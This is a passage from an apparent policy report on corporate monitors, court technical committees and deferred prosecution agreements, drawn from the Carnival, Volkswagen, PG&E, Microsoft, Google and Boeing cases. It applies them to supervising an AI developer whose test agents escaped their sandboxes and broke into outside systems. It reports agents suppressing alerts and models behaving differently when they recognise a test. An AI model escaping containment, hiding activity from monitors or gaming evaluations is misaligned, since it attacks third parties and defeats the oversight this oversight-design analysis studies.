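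| Who receives the reports | The judge, and sometimes the public | The company and prosecutors |
| Who responds to a breach | The judge | Prosecutors, who can extend the term or revive the charges |

The categories overlap. Volkswagen agreed to a monitor in a plea deal, and a judge also put the company on probation. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) allows the division's prosecutors either to choose a monitor themselves or to recommend one to the court or its probation office.

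Galeotti (2025), *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, sets out how the Justice Department's Criminal Division chooses monitors. The company proposes three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Candidates must certify that they have not worked for the company in the past two years and have no financial interest in it. The company must promise not to hire the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends. Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one. A committee and the Deputy Attorney General's office must then approve the choice. The parties aim to finish within 60 business days.

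The monitor then submits a work plan and a budget for the whole job. The company pays, but prosecutors cap the hourly rates and must approve the cost of each phase before it begins. The monitor, the company and the prosecutors meet at least twice a year.

Agreements generally give the monitor access to the company's employees and documents, except legally privileged material. After each review, the monitor writes a report with recommendations. The company normally has to adopt each recommendation within a few months or propose another way to achieve the same result. At the end of the monitorship, the monitor certifies whether the compliance programme is good enough to prevent and detect a repeat.

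If a company breaks a condition of its probation, the judge can add conditions, extend the probation if its term is shorter than five years, or cancel it and sentence the company again for the original crime. A company cannot go to prison, so a new sentence mostly means larger payments or more supervision. For repeated, serious breaches, the guidelines suggest that the judge might appoint a trustee to make sure the company obeys.

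### Carnival prepares for its inspectors

In December 2016 Princess Cruise Lines, a Carnival subsidiary, agreed to plead guilty to seven felonies. The crew of one of its ships had been secretly dumping oily waste at sea, and engineers tried to hide the evidence after a new colleague reported them. In April 2017 a judge fined Princess $40 million and put it on probation for five years. All Carnival-related ships that used US ports had to follow an environmental plan. An outside auditor inspected the ships, and a court-appointed monitor oversaw the plan and the inspections, according to the Department of Justice.

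Marine Log's *Probation violations cost Carnival $20 million* reports that the company, the auditor and the monitor all identified violations in the first two years of supervision, some of them major. But in June 2019 Carnival admitted that it had sent teams to prepare ships for inspection before the auditors arrived, without telling the court. Crew members had also falsified training records on two ships. The Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty* attributes the violations to senior management.

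Carnival paid another $20 million, less than half a day's revenue that year, and accepted closer supervision, including extra audits. One condition required Princess to set up an independent office to investigate incidents. In January 2022, Princess pleaded guilty to failing to do so and agreed to pay another $1 million, as the Miami Herald's *Carnival, its Princess Cruise Lines plead guilty to second probation violation* reports. Princess admitted that its internal investigators could not decide the scope of their investigations and that management had affected and delayed their drafts, according to Insurance Journal's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Probation Violation in Waste Dumping Case* (2022).

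Preparing a ship for an inspection may make that ship cleaner, but it gives the auditor a false picture of the rest of the fleet. An AI developer could do the same thing more easily by tightening the sandbox only for the tests it expected a monitor to examine. The monitor would need a complete list of the company's tests and the right to examine any of them without warning. The dispute over Princess's investigators is also relevant to AI developers. If the managers who approved a test can edit the report on why an agent escaped from it, the monitor may never learn the real cause.

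### Volkswagen and the cars that recognised a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when a car was undergoing a standard US emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

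Under the plea deal announced in January 2017, Volkswagen admitted three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. In June that year, Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, became its monitor for a three-year term. He also served as auditor under separate civil settlements with the federal government and California (Volkswagen 2017 annual report). His team included a deputy monitor for emissions and environmental matters, according to Beveridge & Diamond (2020), a law firm that took part. The monitorship did not cover Porsche, part of the Volkswagen group.

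During those years the company adopted a single code of conduct for all its businesses and expanded its whistleblower system, the Associated Press (2020) reports. In October 2019 it got 90 more days to test and adjust its reforms before Thompson decided whether to certify them. Volkswagen says his last audit report, in June 2020, found no new violations of the settlements it covered. Thompson announced in September that the company had met its commitments.

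Volkswagen is the most encouraging of the three cases, but it is hard to say how much the monitor contributed. The scandal had cost the company more than $33 billion in fines and settlements, according to the Associated Press, which gave its managers another reason to change. Volkswagen had also stopped selling diesel passenger cars in the United States, so its American business could no longer repeat the offence.

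Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, as the software in Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI developer might not know that its model's behaviour changes and could mislead a monitor without meaning to. The monitor should therefore read records of agents doing ordinary work inside the company, as the researchers measured Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads.

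### PG&E's five years

In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (Dalton, 2022) describes the six felony convictions that followed in 2016. The judge fined the company $3 million, the legal maximum, and ordered five years of probation with a monitor, starting in January 2017.

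The next disasters came from PG&E's power lines. The supervising judge, William Alsup, wrote in the *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022) that while on probation PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires, which destroyed or damaged 23,956 structures and killed 113 people. It had pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter for the 2018 Camp Fire alone. Alsup said that the court had tried hard to rehabilitate the company but that he "must acknowledge failure".

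Some reforms worked, at least for a time. After the fires of 2017, Alsup proposed requiring PG&E to switch off lines threatened by dangerous trees before a windstorm. The company objected strongly, partly because its customers depended on the power. Alsup did not order the change but kept urging it, and PG&E later adopted its own shutoff programme. In 2019, despite severe windstorms, none of its local distribution lines started a fire. Photographs showed hundreds of trees and branches lying on lines that would have been live without the shutoffs.

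Customers complained about the outages, and PG&E loosened its shutoff rules so that more lines stayed on. In 2020 a tree fell on one of its lines in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. A monitor who checked only whether PG&E still had a shutoff programme would have missed that the company had weakened the part that made it effective.

Alsup also examined how PG&E handled the first hours of the 2021 Dixie Fire. The company learned at dawn that two customers on a remote line had lost power. It knew a tree might be lying against a live wire and slowly heating up, but it left the line on until an employee reached the spot late that afternoon and found a fire. The line was still powering only one customer, who had a battery backup. Alsup thought PG&E should have considered the severity of the possible harm as well as its likelihood, and switched off the line until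 it found the fault.

By Alsup's reasoning, OpenAI should not have restarted its hacking tests in early July before it could explain both the outage and what another team had seen in May. A few days' delay would have done little harm compared with what a capable hacking agent might do.

PG&E's use of contractors also caused problems. The company paid outside firms to find and remove dangerous trees, and Alsup and the monitor found much of the work sloppy. After a fire the company blamed its contractors, and it often had to ask them for records it should have kept itself. Alsup eventually made PG&E hire and train at least 30 inspectors of its own, and regretted not requiring more. A monitor at an AI developer would also need access to contractors' systems and records. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in July that an outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet.

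PG&E began its probation with decades of neglected tree work, and Alsup estimated that it was still at least seven years from catching up when the term ended. No monitor could have cleared those trees in five years, and the fires might have been worse without the court's pressure. But the danger remained when probation ended. Alsup had invited federal prosecutors to ask for an extension, but they declined, ABC10 reports. He would not extend the term on his own, especially because the closest precedent seemed to forbid a term longer than five years.

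### What happens after the monitor leaves?

*Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) provides the most direct statistical evidence on how monitors usually perform. It studied companies that had made agreements with prosecutors to avoid a conviction. Only some of the agreements required a monitor. A monitor was associated with 18–25% fewer violations while on site, but the improvement did not last after the monitor left.

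Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random. Gallo and colleagues found that companies with more serious violations were more likely to have one, while those that had reported their own wrongdoing or had more independent directors were less likely. If the monitored companies were worse to begin with, simply comparing them with unmonitored companies would make monitors look less effective than they are. But agreements that required a monitor were more likely to require changes to the board, so some of the improvement may have come from new directors.

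The figures are also hard to interpret because the study could count only violations that somebody found. A monitor may uncover some that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so the true reduction might be larger than 25%. Or it might be smaller, because companies may hide their violations better while a monitor is watching, as Carnival tried to do with its ships.

The result applies more readily to companies that break many small rules than to those that risk one disaster. A 20% fall in workplace or pollution violations is useful, but we can't infer from it that a monitor would make a large AI break-in 20% less likely. The fading effect is probably the more important finding for AI developers, because they will be testing more capable agents long after any monitor's term ends.

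Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, compared companies that made agreements to avoid conviction with companies that pleaded guilty. The agreements were associated with fewer later crimes and less accounting misconduct, but with more regulatory violations. Her study examined the type of settlement, not the presence of a monitor, so it does not show whether a monitor works better after a conviction. The mixed results do suggest that how well a settlement appears to work can depend on which kinds of misconduct a researcher counts.

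### Cost, independence and secrecy

Companies often complain about the expense of monitors. In 2013 a judge appointed an antitrust monitor at Apple after finding that it had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. The monitor's first bill was about $138,000 for two weeks' work, and Apple fought his fees and the scope of his inquiries. The money was trivial for Apple, as it would be for OpenAI. The greater burden is the time engineers and managers must spend answering questions, which a monitor can reduce by concentrating on the riskiest tests.

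Independence is harder to secure, because the company usually proposes the candidates and pays the monitor. A monitor who hopes for more such work also has a reason to seem reasonable to other companies. The two-year hiring ban prevents the most obvious reward, a job at the company, and prosecutors can reject every candidate the company proposes. Having a judge choose the monitor could reduce the problem further, though the company would still pay.

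Outsiders can rarely check the results of a monitorship. The Daily Journal's *The secret life of corporate monitors* quotes a critic who called the monitors' work "entirely a black box", since the public sees no part of their reports. In 2017 a federal appeals court kept a monitor's report on the bank HSBC sealed after a member of the public asked to see it. Defenders of secrecy argue that employees speak more freely in private and that a published report could expose trade secrets. A published report on an AI developer could also show other people how agents escaped. A judge could require a public summary and keep those details sealed. Volkswagen published the annual reports from Thompson's work as its auditor, so some disclosure is possible.

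A monitor can also end up just checking paperwork. Ford and Hess (2009) describe the typical agreement as requiring the company to stop its wrongful practices and build a better compliance programme. It is much easier to confirm that a programme exists than that people follow it. Dan Ray, a monitor interviewed by the Daily Journal, tried to avoid this by visiting plants in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America and talking to everyone from the chairman to junior sales staff. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to sit with the engineers while they set up a test, and to test whether an agent could get out of the sandbox.

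### The Justice Department's current policy

Federal prosecutors now use monitors sparingly. JD Supra reports that roughly one in three corporate settlements included a monitor in the five years before October 2018. Prosecutors' enthusiasm for monitors has risen and fallen with each administration since. In May 2025 Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits against its cost and the disruption to the business, and never to use one as a punishment.

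Prosecutors must consider whether a repeat would seriously harm US interests, whether another regulator can supervise the company, how good its compliance programme is at the time of the settlement, and whether it has tested its new controls. At the end of the agreement, company leaders must also certify, under penalty of law, that they have an effective programme. Galeotti regards this certification as a strong incentive even without a monitor.

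The department then ended several monitorships early, including those at the commodities trader Glencore, the bank NatWest and the waste company Stericycle, according to Guidepost Solutions' *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships*. Guidepost sells monitoring services, so it has an interest in the policy. Davis Polk (2025) reports that in December 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, repeated that monitors would be used only in rare cases.

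Since 10 March 2026, one policy has covered all of the US Department of Justice's corporate criminal cases. Under this policy, a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully will not have to accept a monitor, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). A company whose report does not qualify as voluntary can still usually avoid both prosecution and a monitor if it cooperates and fixes the problem, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*.

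This policy rewards companies for searching their own records, which matters because victims often fail to notice a break-in. But reporting an incident does not prove that a company has found its cause. A developer might disclose every escape and still lack the skill to prevent the next one, and prosecutors would have given up the chance to place an expert inside the company.

The argument for a monitor under Galeotti's four questions is stronger at OpenAI than at a bank. The United States has no established regulator that supervises how AI developers test their agents, and the new safeguards have only a short track record. OpenAI would reply that it has already improved its controls and brought in METR to investigate, and Galeotti told prosecutors to give credit for such voluntary steps. A federal monitor seems unlikely under the March policy unless a company hides an incident or refuses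 to cooperate.

California's courts do not have to follow the department's policy. The state's Unfair Competition Law allows a judge to appoint a receiver and make other orders needed to prevent unlawful practices. A judge could therefore order outside supervision in the state's suit against OpenAI, or approve a settlement that includes it, without a criminal conviction.

### What would a monitor at an AI developer need to see?

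On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance at companies that develop or use AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's AI task force, urged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". The questions in the guidance would be a reasonable starting point for a monitor's work plan, though the guidance creates no new legal duties and does not require anyone to appoint a monitor.

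In *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, Robinson (2026) reports that prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records reliably show what people told an AI system to do, what warnings they received and what the system did. Prosecutors should also ask whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies. They should question choices such as an arrangement in which the AI provider keeps no record of what users ask or what the model answers.

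The guidance also says that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves make a programme effective (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A company can receive credit for a well-designed programme even if it fails to prevent misconduct, especially if it detects the problem in time to fix and report it. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, the developer, which counts against OpenAI by that standard.

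A monitor would need a complete list of high-risk tests, records of the agents' commands and network connections, and records of who approved each test and which safeguards they removed. The company should store these records where neither the agents nor the team running the test can change them, since OpenAI has reported that its internal agents suppressed alerts. The monitor should also see every report of unexpected internet access, including those that staff closed without finding a cause.

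Lawyers have led many monitorships, but a lawyer could not do this work alone. The team would need security engineers who can try to break out of a sandbox, investigators who can reconstruct an intrusion, and machine-learning researchers who understand how training and testing affect an agent. Anthropic's widened search covered 481 million records, too many for people to read, so a team would have to search the logs with AI and check samples itself. It should not rely only on a model from the company it was monitoring. A court could give the narrower job of inspecting software to a technical committee.

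Few people have these skills, and many of them work for AI developers or own shares in them. Galeotti's conflict rules would exclude anyone who had recently worked for the company, and might exclude METR from monitoring OpenAI because of its earlier investigation there. A tight cap on hourly rates would leave even fewer candidates. Prosecutors could accept a team whose leader has no ties to the industry and require its engineers to sell their shares and disclose their past work.

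Some of the team might also need security clearances, for example to examine tests that use classified information about weapons. Only the government can grant these, usually after months of checks and normally to US citizens. Export rules could similarly restrict a foreign engineer's access to controlled technology. The monitor can do much of the work without a copy of the model, by reading records and running checks on the company's own machines, which would reduce the risk of leaks.

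A monitor reading incident reports from across OpenAI in early July might have linked the outage to the warning signs from May. But companies usually have months to adopt a monitor's recommendations, and these tests resumed within days. The court's order would need to bar high-risk tests after an unexplained escape until the company has answered the monitor's questions in writing.

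## How can a court supervise software it cannot assess itself?

When a developer tells a judge that it has repaired its sandbox, the judge can't check the code herself. Antitrust judges had the same problem with Microsoft and later with Google, whose products few outsiders understood in detail. In both cases the court's order created a technical committee to study the company's software and tell the government whether the company was obeying the order.

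### Microsoft's protocol documents

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system. An appeals court upheld the central finding in 2001 but cancelled an order to split the company in two. Microsoft then settled with the department and nine states, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) turned the settlement into a court order.

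Some parts of the order were simple, such as the ban on punishing computer makers for installing a rival's browser. The most troublesome term required Microsoft to license communications protocols, the rules that computers follow to exchange information. It covered the protocols that connected Windows PCs to Microsoft's own server software, so that other companies could build servers that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's did. Those companies needed an accurate written description of each protocol, and Microsoft did not have a complete set.

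Microsoft and the plaintiffs each chose one member of the committee, and those two chose the third. All three had to be experts in software design and programming. They had a permanent office on Microsoft's campus and could interview any employee, copy any document and study the source code. They could also hire staff at Microsoft's expense if the plaintiffs approved.

The committee's engineers tested the documents by trying to build working software from them and kept finding gaps and errors. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the material. Justice Department court papers show that the parties moved the end of the protocol terms from November 2007 to November 2009. In January 2008 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia extended most of the states' remaining terms to the same date, over Microsoft's objection. The Justice Department later asked for at least 18 more months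 to ensure the quality of the documents, and Microsoft agreed.

More than 400 Microsoft employees worked on the documentation, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft antitrust deal set to expire* (2011). A Justice Department court filing (2011) shows that the committee was still working through errors with the company three weeks before the order expired. The order was meant to last five years but lasted eight and a half.

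Opinions differ on what the order achieved. The Justice Department's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) credited the case and the order with allowing the market to operate fairly and openly. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in *Microsoft: A Remedial Failure* (2009) that the order had not restored the competition that Microsoft's conduct had destroyed. Neither was neutral, since the department was judging its own case and Shapiro had testified for states that wanted a tougher remedy. William Page and Seldon Childers studied the protocol licences in 2007 and found that the licensing requirement had become a huge software project with little effect on competition.

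Windows still ran on about nine in ten desktop computers in 2011. Microsoft had lost ground to Google on the web and to Apple and Google on phones, but nobody can say how much it would have lost without the order.

For AI developers, the committee's work is more informative than the market's later history. The committee found faults that Microsoft had missed or left uncorrected, and got many of them fixed. But the work took years, partly because the order required Microsoft to produce something new and difficult. An order to keep an existing test environment disconnected from the internet should be much quicker to check.

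### Apple's quarrel with its monitor

In 2013, Judge Denise Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer and former inspector general of the Justice Department, to monitor Apple for two years in the e-books case. His job was to review Apple's antitrust policies and training, not its software.

Apple objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour and to his early requests to interview senior executives and directors. The order required him to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, so Apple argued that he had started too soon and was behaving like an investigator. Cote refused to remove him. In February 2014 an appeals court let his work continue on the understanding that he could seek only documents and interviews relevant to Apple's policies and training, and could not investigate whether employees were breaking antitrust law again.

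In May 2015, the appeals court rejected Apple's attempt to disqualify Bromwich, and a month later it upheld the underlying order. His term ended that October. The Justice Department did not ask to extend it because it thought Apple had greatly improved its antitrust programme, but it also complained about how Apple had treated him.

The dispute shows how much a monitor's job description matters. If a judge told a monitor to review OpenAI's "testing policies", the company could argue that this did not cover the records of a particular run, so the order would have to list those records.

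### Google and a changing market

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered Google to change its contracts and share some search data with rivals, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains.

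AI was one reason for Mehta's caution. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, as quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. Investors were putting enormous sums into chatbots that might weaken Google without court intervention, and he doubted his ability to predict the result. But he said he would reconsider banning Google's payments for default placement if competition failed to recover.

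Mehta was also "wary of being called in as a referee to the minutiae" of carrying out the final order, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which he issued with the order that December. A committee of five experts would handle most of the details. But both sides wanted Google to be able to bring objections to him, so he gave it a broad right to do so, though he doubted that the parties would bring him only the important ones.

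Setting up the committee has taken most of a year. Mehta appointed Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd on 21 January, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). The parties then argued about pay. PYMNTS reports that the government wanted full-time members paid like senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members paid more like expert witnesses.

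The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) reports that the three members became fully engaged only on 30 March, almost four months after the order. In early May they still could not see Google's source code, because the parties had not signed the necessary agreement. On 2 April the government forwarded the members' request to interview a Google employee who knew about data security, but a month later Google had not named one. The government also rejected Google's first candidate for compliance officer, the employee who would oversee the reforms inside the company.

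Mehta later appointed the last two members, the Yale professor Dirk Bergemann and the technology executive CJ Saretto, Courthouse News reports. Chris May (2026) reports in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that Mehta decided in June that Google should have more information about the committee. The Justice Department's *Joint Status Report* (2026) shows the parties negotiating in July over whether anyone could force the committee's staff to testify. A further Justice Department filing (2026) shows that in August they were discussing who would cover the staff's legal risks and where the staff could work afterwards.

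In the spring, the government expected rivals to start receiving data no earlier than late autumn 2026. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since accused the government of demanding measures that go beyond Mehta's ruling.

An appeals court could still change or cancel the arrangement. Google wants it to overturn the monopoly ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states want a tougher remedy. Google and the Justice Department have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

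Critics think judges rely on supervision to avoid harder decisions. In September 2026 another judge declined to break up Google's advertising business and instead ordered changes in its conduct. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges found serious violations and then left Google able to repeat them. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. Google's rivals are only now due to receive any data, so it is too early to say whether the search order has worked.

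### The choices in a supervision order

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) against Google borrows heavily from the Microsoft order, but Judge Mehta changed several terms.

| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three: one chosen by each side, the third by those two | Five: one each chosen by the US government, a group of states and Google, the other two by those three |
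| Time since working for the company or a competitor | One year | Six months |
| Wait before working for them again | Two years | One year |
| Reports to the plaintiffs | Every six months | Every three months at first, then every six |
| Use of reports as evidence | Forbidden | Allowed, but only to enforce this order |
| Planned term | Five years | Six years |

Each company chose one member of the committee but could not veto the others. The same arrangement seems sensible for an AI developer, because its nominee may know where to look. The shorter waiting periods in Google's case would also help a court recruit from the few people who understand agents, provided those recruits sold any shares they held in the industry.

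Both orders make the company pay. If Google thinks a bill is unreasonable, it must prove this to the judge and set the disputed money aside in the meantime. Failing to pay promptly is itself a violation. These terms should discourage fights like Apple's with Bromwich.

Under both orders, the committee can demand documents, data and reports from the company but cannot make the company change its conduct. The committee investigates complaints, suggests solutions and reports to the plaintiffs, who decide whether to go to the judge. Judges have legal reasons for keeping outside experts in an advisory role. In 1998 an appeals court cancelled the appointment of the law professor Lawrence Lessig in an earlier Microsoft dispute because the trial judge had given him decisions that a judge should make. In 2007 an EU court held that the European Commission could not delegate its investigative powers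 to an outside trustee and make Microsoft pay for the trustee.

An adviser's findings are more useful if a court can consider them. Under the Microsoft order, the plaintiffs would have had to prove a violation with their own evidence, even if the committee had already found it. Supporters of that rule could argue that engineers speak more freely when their words cannot end up in court. Mehta's compromise would suit an AI case reasonably well. The state could use a report to show that OpenAI had skipped a required check, but a company suing OpenAI for damages could not. OpenAI would therefore have less reason to resist the committee.

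The secrecy rules are harder to adapt. Members of both committees must keep what they learn confidential and may not speak publicly about their work. But if a committee at an AI developer discovered that agents had entered a hospital's network, the hospital would need to be told immediately. The order should require the developer to tell it, and let the committee do so if the developer delays.

The Google case also shows how a company can benefit from delay, since Google keeps its data while the parties negotiate over the committee. A judge could reverse that incentive for an AI developer by barring high-risk tests until the committee has started work. The Google order already includes a similar pause. If Google proposes certain changes to its advertising agreements and the plaintiffs take their objections to the judge, Google must wait at least two weeks, or until the judge rules. A judge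 could impose the same wait on a developer that wanted to loosen its sandbox.

### Keeping the order up to date

The order against Google lasts six years, during which the company's AI products will change many times. Mehta therefore defined the AI products covered by the order by what they do. One of their main functions must be answering questions on a wide variety of topics from public information. The government had wanted to include anything that used generative AI, but Mehta thought this would cover products unrelated to search. An order about agents could similarly cover any run in which a model can carry out commands and staff have removed its hacking filters, whatever the model is called.

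The order also leaves some technical rules for later, such as the data-security standards that Google's rivals must meet. The committee recommends these standards and the plaintiffs approve them, so nobody has to ask the judge to amend the order when security practice changes. A committee could update the checks for a sandbox in the same way. But a judge can punish a company only for breaking clear terms, so the sandbox order itself would have to forbid any test until the company has passed the current checks.

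Mehta refused to impose a general ban on Google circumventing the order because he thought it would be too vague (September ruling, extracted in Picker (2025), *Antitrust*). But he told the committee to immediately alert the plaintiffs if it suspects circumvention, and they can then ask him for a more specific rule. The same arrangement would be useful with an AI developer, which might move a forbidden test to a contractor or rename it.

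Rivals that want Google's data must show every year that they still qualify. The government had suggested auditing them when suspicions arose, but Mehta replied that "audits are conducted in hindsight, not with foresight" and that the damage might already be done. Yearly checks are too infrequent for AI, since developers replace their models within months. The developer should have to requalify whenever it tests a new model, gives agents new tools or changes the sandbox.

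Finally, an order needs a way to continue if the work runs late. The Microsoft order let the plaintiffs seek one extension of up to two years, but only if the court had found a pattern of wilful and systematic violations. Slow documentation did not fit that description, so the extensions depended on Microsoft's agreement or the judge's general power to modify an order. Google's order lets the judge modify it at any time. The plaintiffs can also ask him to reimpose it for at least four more years if they find, within four years after it expires, that Google broke it.

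### What could a committee check in an agent test?

A committee can check a protocol document by building software from it. If the software fails because the document omits a step, the committee can find the same omission the next day. An agent is harder to check because it may behave well in a thousand runs and break into a stranger's computer in the next.

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs. If runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of a break-in, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At Anthropic's rate, a committee that repeated the tests 1,000 times under the same faulty conditions would have about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in. It would need roughly 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance. These figures are a rough guide, because four of the six runs with break-ins hit the same organisation, so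 the real runs were probably not independent. The committee would also have to repeat the tests for the next model.

A promise that an agent will never attack an outside system is therefore a poor term for a committee to certify. It could check the conditions of the test much more easily:

| Term | How the committee could check it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has no route to the internet | Read the settings and try to get out | A route that nobody has discovered |
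| The company keeps complete logs | Compare them with the cloud provider's network records | Activity that never leaves the sandbox |
| A named person approves each test | Compare the time of approval with the start of the run | Whether that person understood the risk |
| Someone is watching and can stop the run | Stage a harmless escape without warning and time the response | A slower or better-hidden escape |

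A staged escape before the attack on Hugging Face could have shown whether anyone at OpenAI would notice agents leaving the sandbox. But a company might pass every check and still run a test that was too dangerous to attempt. A committee can give an opinion on judgements such as "reasonable care" and "acceptable risk", but it cannot verify them as it can a network setting.

Committees in antitrust cases also get help from outsiders, which a committee at an AI developer would lack. Companies that licensed Microsoft's protocols had good reason to complain if the documents were wrong. Google's rivals are watching its committee closely, and *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a contributor who works for DuckDuckGo, a competing search engine. Nobody outside an AI developer uses its sandbox, and a victim may not notice a break-in.

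Most of the warnings would have to come from the developer's own staff. The Microsoft and Google orders let a committee protect the identities of outsiders who complain, and an order against an AI developer could extend that protection to employees. Under such an order, the OpenAI team that saw an agent using a message board in late May could have told the committee directly, without relying on the company to warn whoever restarted the tests in July.

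## What does a deferred prosecution agreement achieve?

Microsoft and Google each spent years in court before a judge sent outside engineers to inspect their software. Prosecutors can put a company under supervision much sooner with a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), because they agree on the terms with the company before filing charges. But nobody tests the evidence at a trial, and in the United States a judge has almost no say over the terms.

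### From charge to dismissal

Boeing's agreement over the 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes in five months killed 346 people, follows the usual pattern. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Under the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing waived its right to a speedy trial and admitted a detailed statement of facts. If prosecutors revived the charge, they could use the statement as evidence and Boeing could not dispute it. A company that signs such a statement therefore gives up most of its defence before the reforms begin.

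The company also pays money under the agreement. Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Another $1.77 billion was for airlines that had lost money while the 737 MAX was grounded, less whatever Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million was for the families of people killed in 737 MAX crashes.

The agreement then runs for a fixed term, in Boeing's case three years. Boeing had to cooperate with investigators, maintain a programme to prevent and detect fraud, and report to prosecutors at least every three months. If it complied, prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charge six months after the term ended. If it did not, they could extend the term by up to a year or prosecute Boeing for any federal crime they knew about, including the one already charged. Boeing would have 30 days to respond to a finding of breach, but prosecutors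 alone would decide whether it had broken the agreement.

A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) contains many of the same promises, usually without a charge. A guilty plea leads to a conviction and gives the judge much more power:

| | NPA | DPA | Guilty plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do prosecutors file a charge? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Does the company have a conviction? | No | Not if it complies | Yes |
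| What can a US judge do? | Usually nothing | Approve a pause in the case | Reject the plea, or accept it and sentence the company |
| What follows a breach? | Prosecutors can file charges | Prosecutors can revive the charge | The judge can punish a breach of probation |

### Who can reject the terms?

A US judge becomes involved in a DPA mainly because federal law normally requires a trial within 70 days, and prosecutors need the court's approval to pause that deadline. In 2015 a judge refused to approve an agreement with Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, because he thought the terms were too lenient. According to Justia's *United States v. Fokker Servs. B.V* (2016), Fokker had reported its own possible violations of sanctions and export law and had agreed to 18 months of cooperation and reform.

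The D.C. Circuit overturned a trial judge's refusal to approve a deferred prosecution agreement in *US v. Fokker Services BV* (2016). A judge may check that the pause in prosecution is really meant to let the company demonstrate good conduct, but may not reject the agreement because the charges or conditions seem too lenient. The Constitution leaves those decisions to prosecutors.

Another judge, John Gleeson, approved an agreement with the bank HSBC on condition that he could oversee how the parties carried it out. Fox and Orpett, in *Second Circuit Limits District Courts’ Supervision of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, explain that prosecutors had accused HSBC of failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money and of violating sanctions. According to Savarese, Levene and colleagues (2017), in *Second Circuit Limits Judicial Scrutiny of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, the appeals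 court substantially limited this kind of oversight when it overturned Gleeson's order to publish the monitor's report. It held that he had intruded on the executive branch's duty to enforce the law.

These rulings make sense, because a judge who could demand harsher charges would be acting as a prosecutor in a case they also preside over. But the rulings also mean that if prosecutors accept weak reforms, usually nobody outside the negotiation can require them to seek better ones.

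British judges have more control. Under the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a judge must find that an agreement serves the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. The judge considers this in private during negotiations and again once the terms are settled, then gives reasons in public. If prosecutors later allege a breach, a judge decides whether one occurred. Judges approved the Serious Fraud Office's first twelve agreements, so the scrutiny may mainly affect what prosecutors propose. British prosecutors can offer a DPA only for listed economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. The list doesn't include the offences in the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main hacking law.

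### Siemens, Ericsson and foreign bribery

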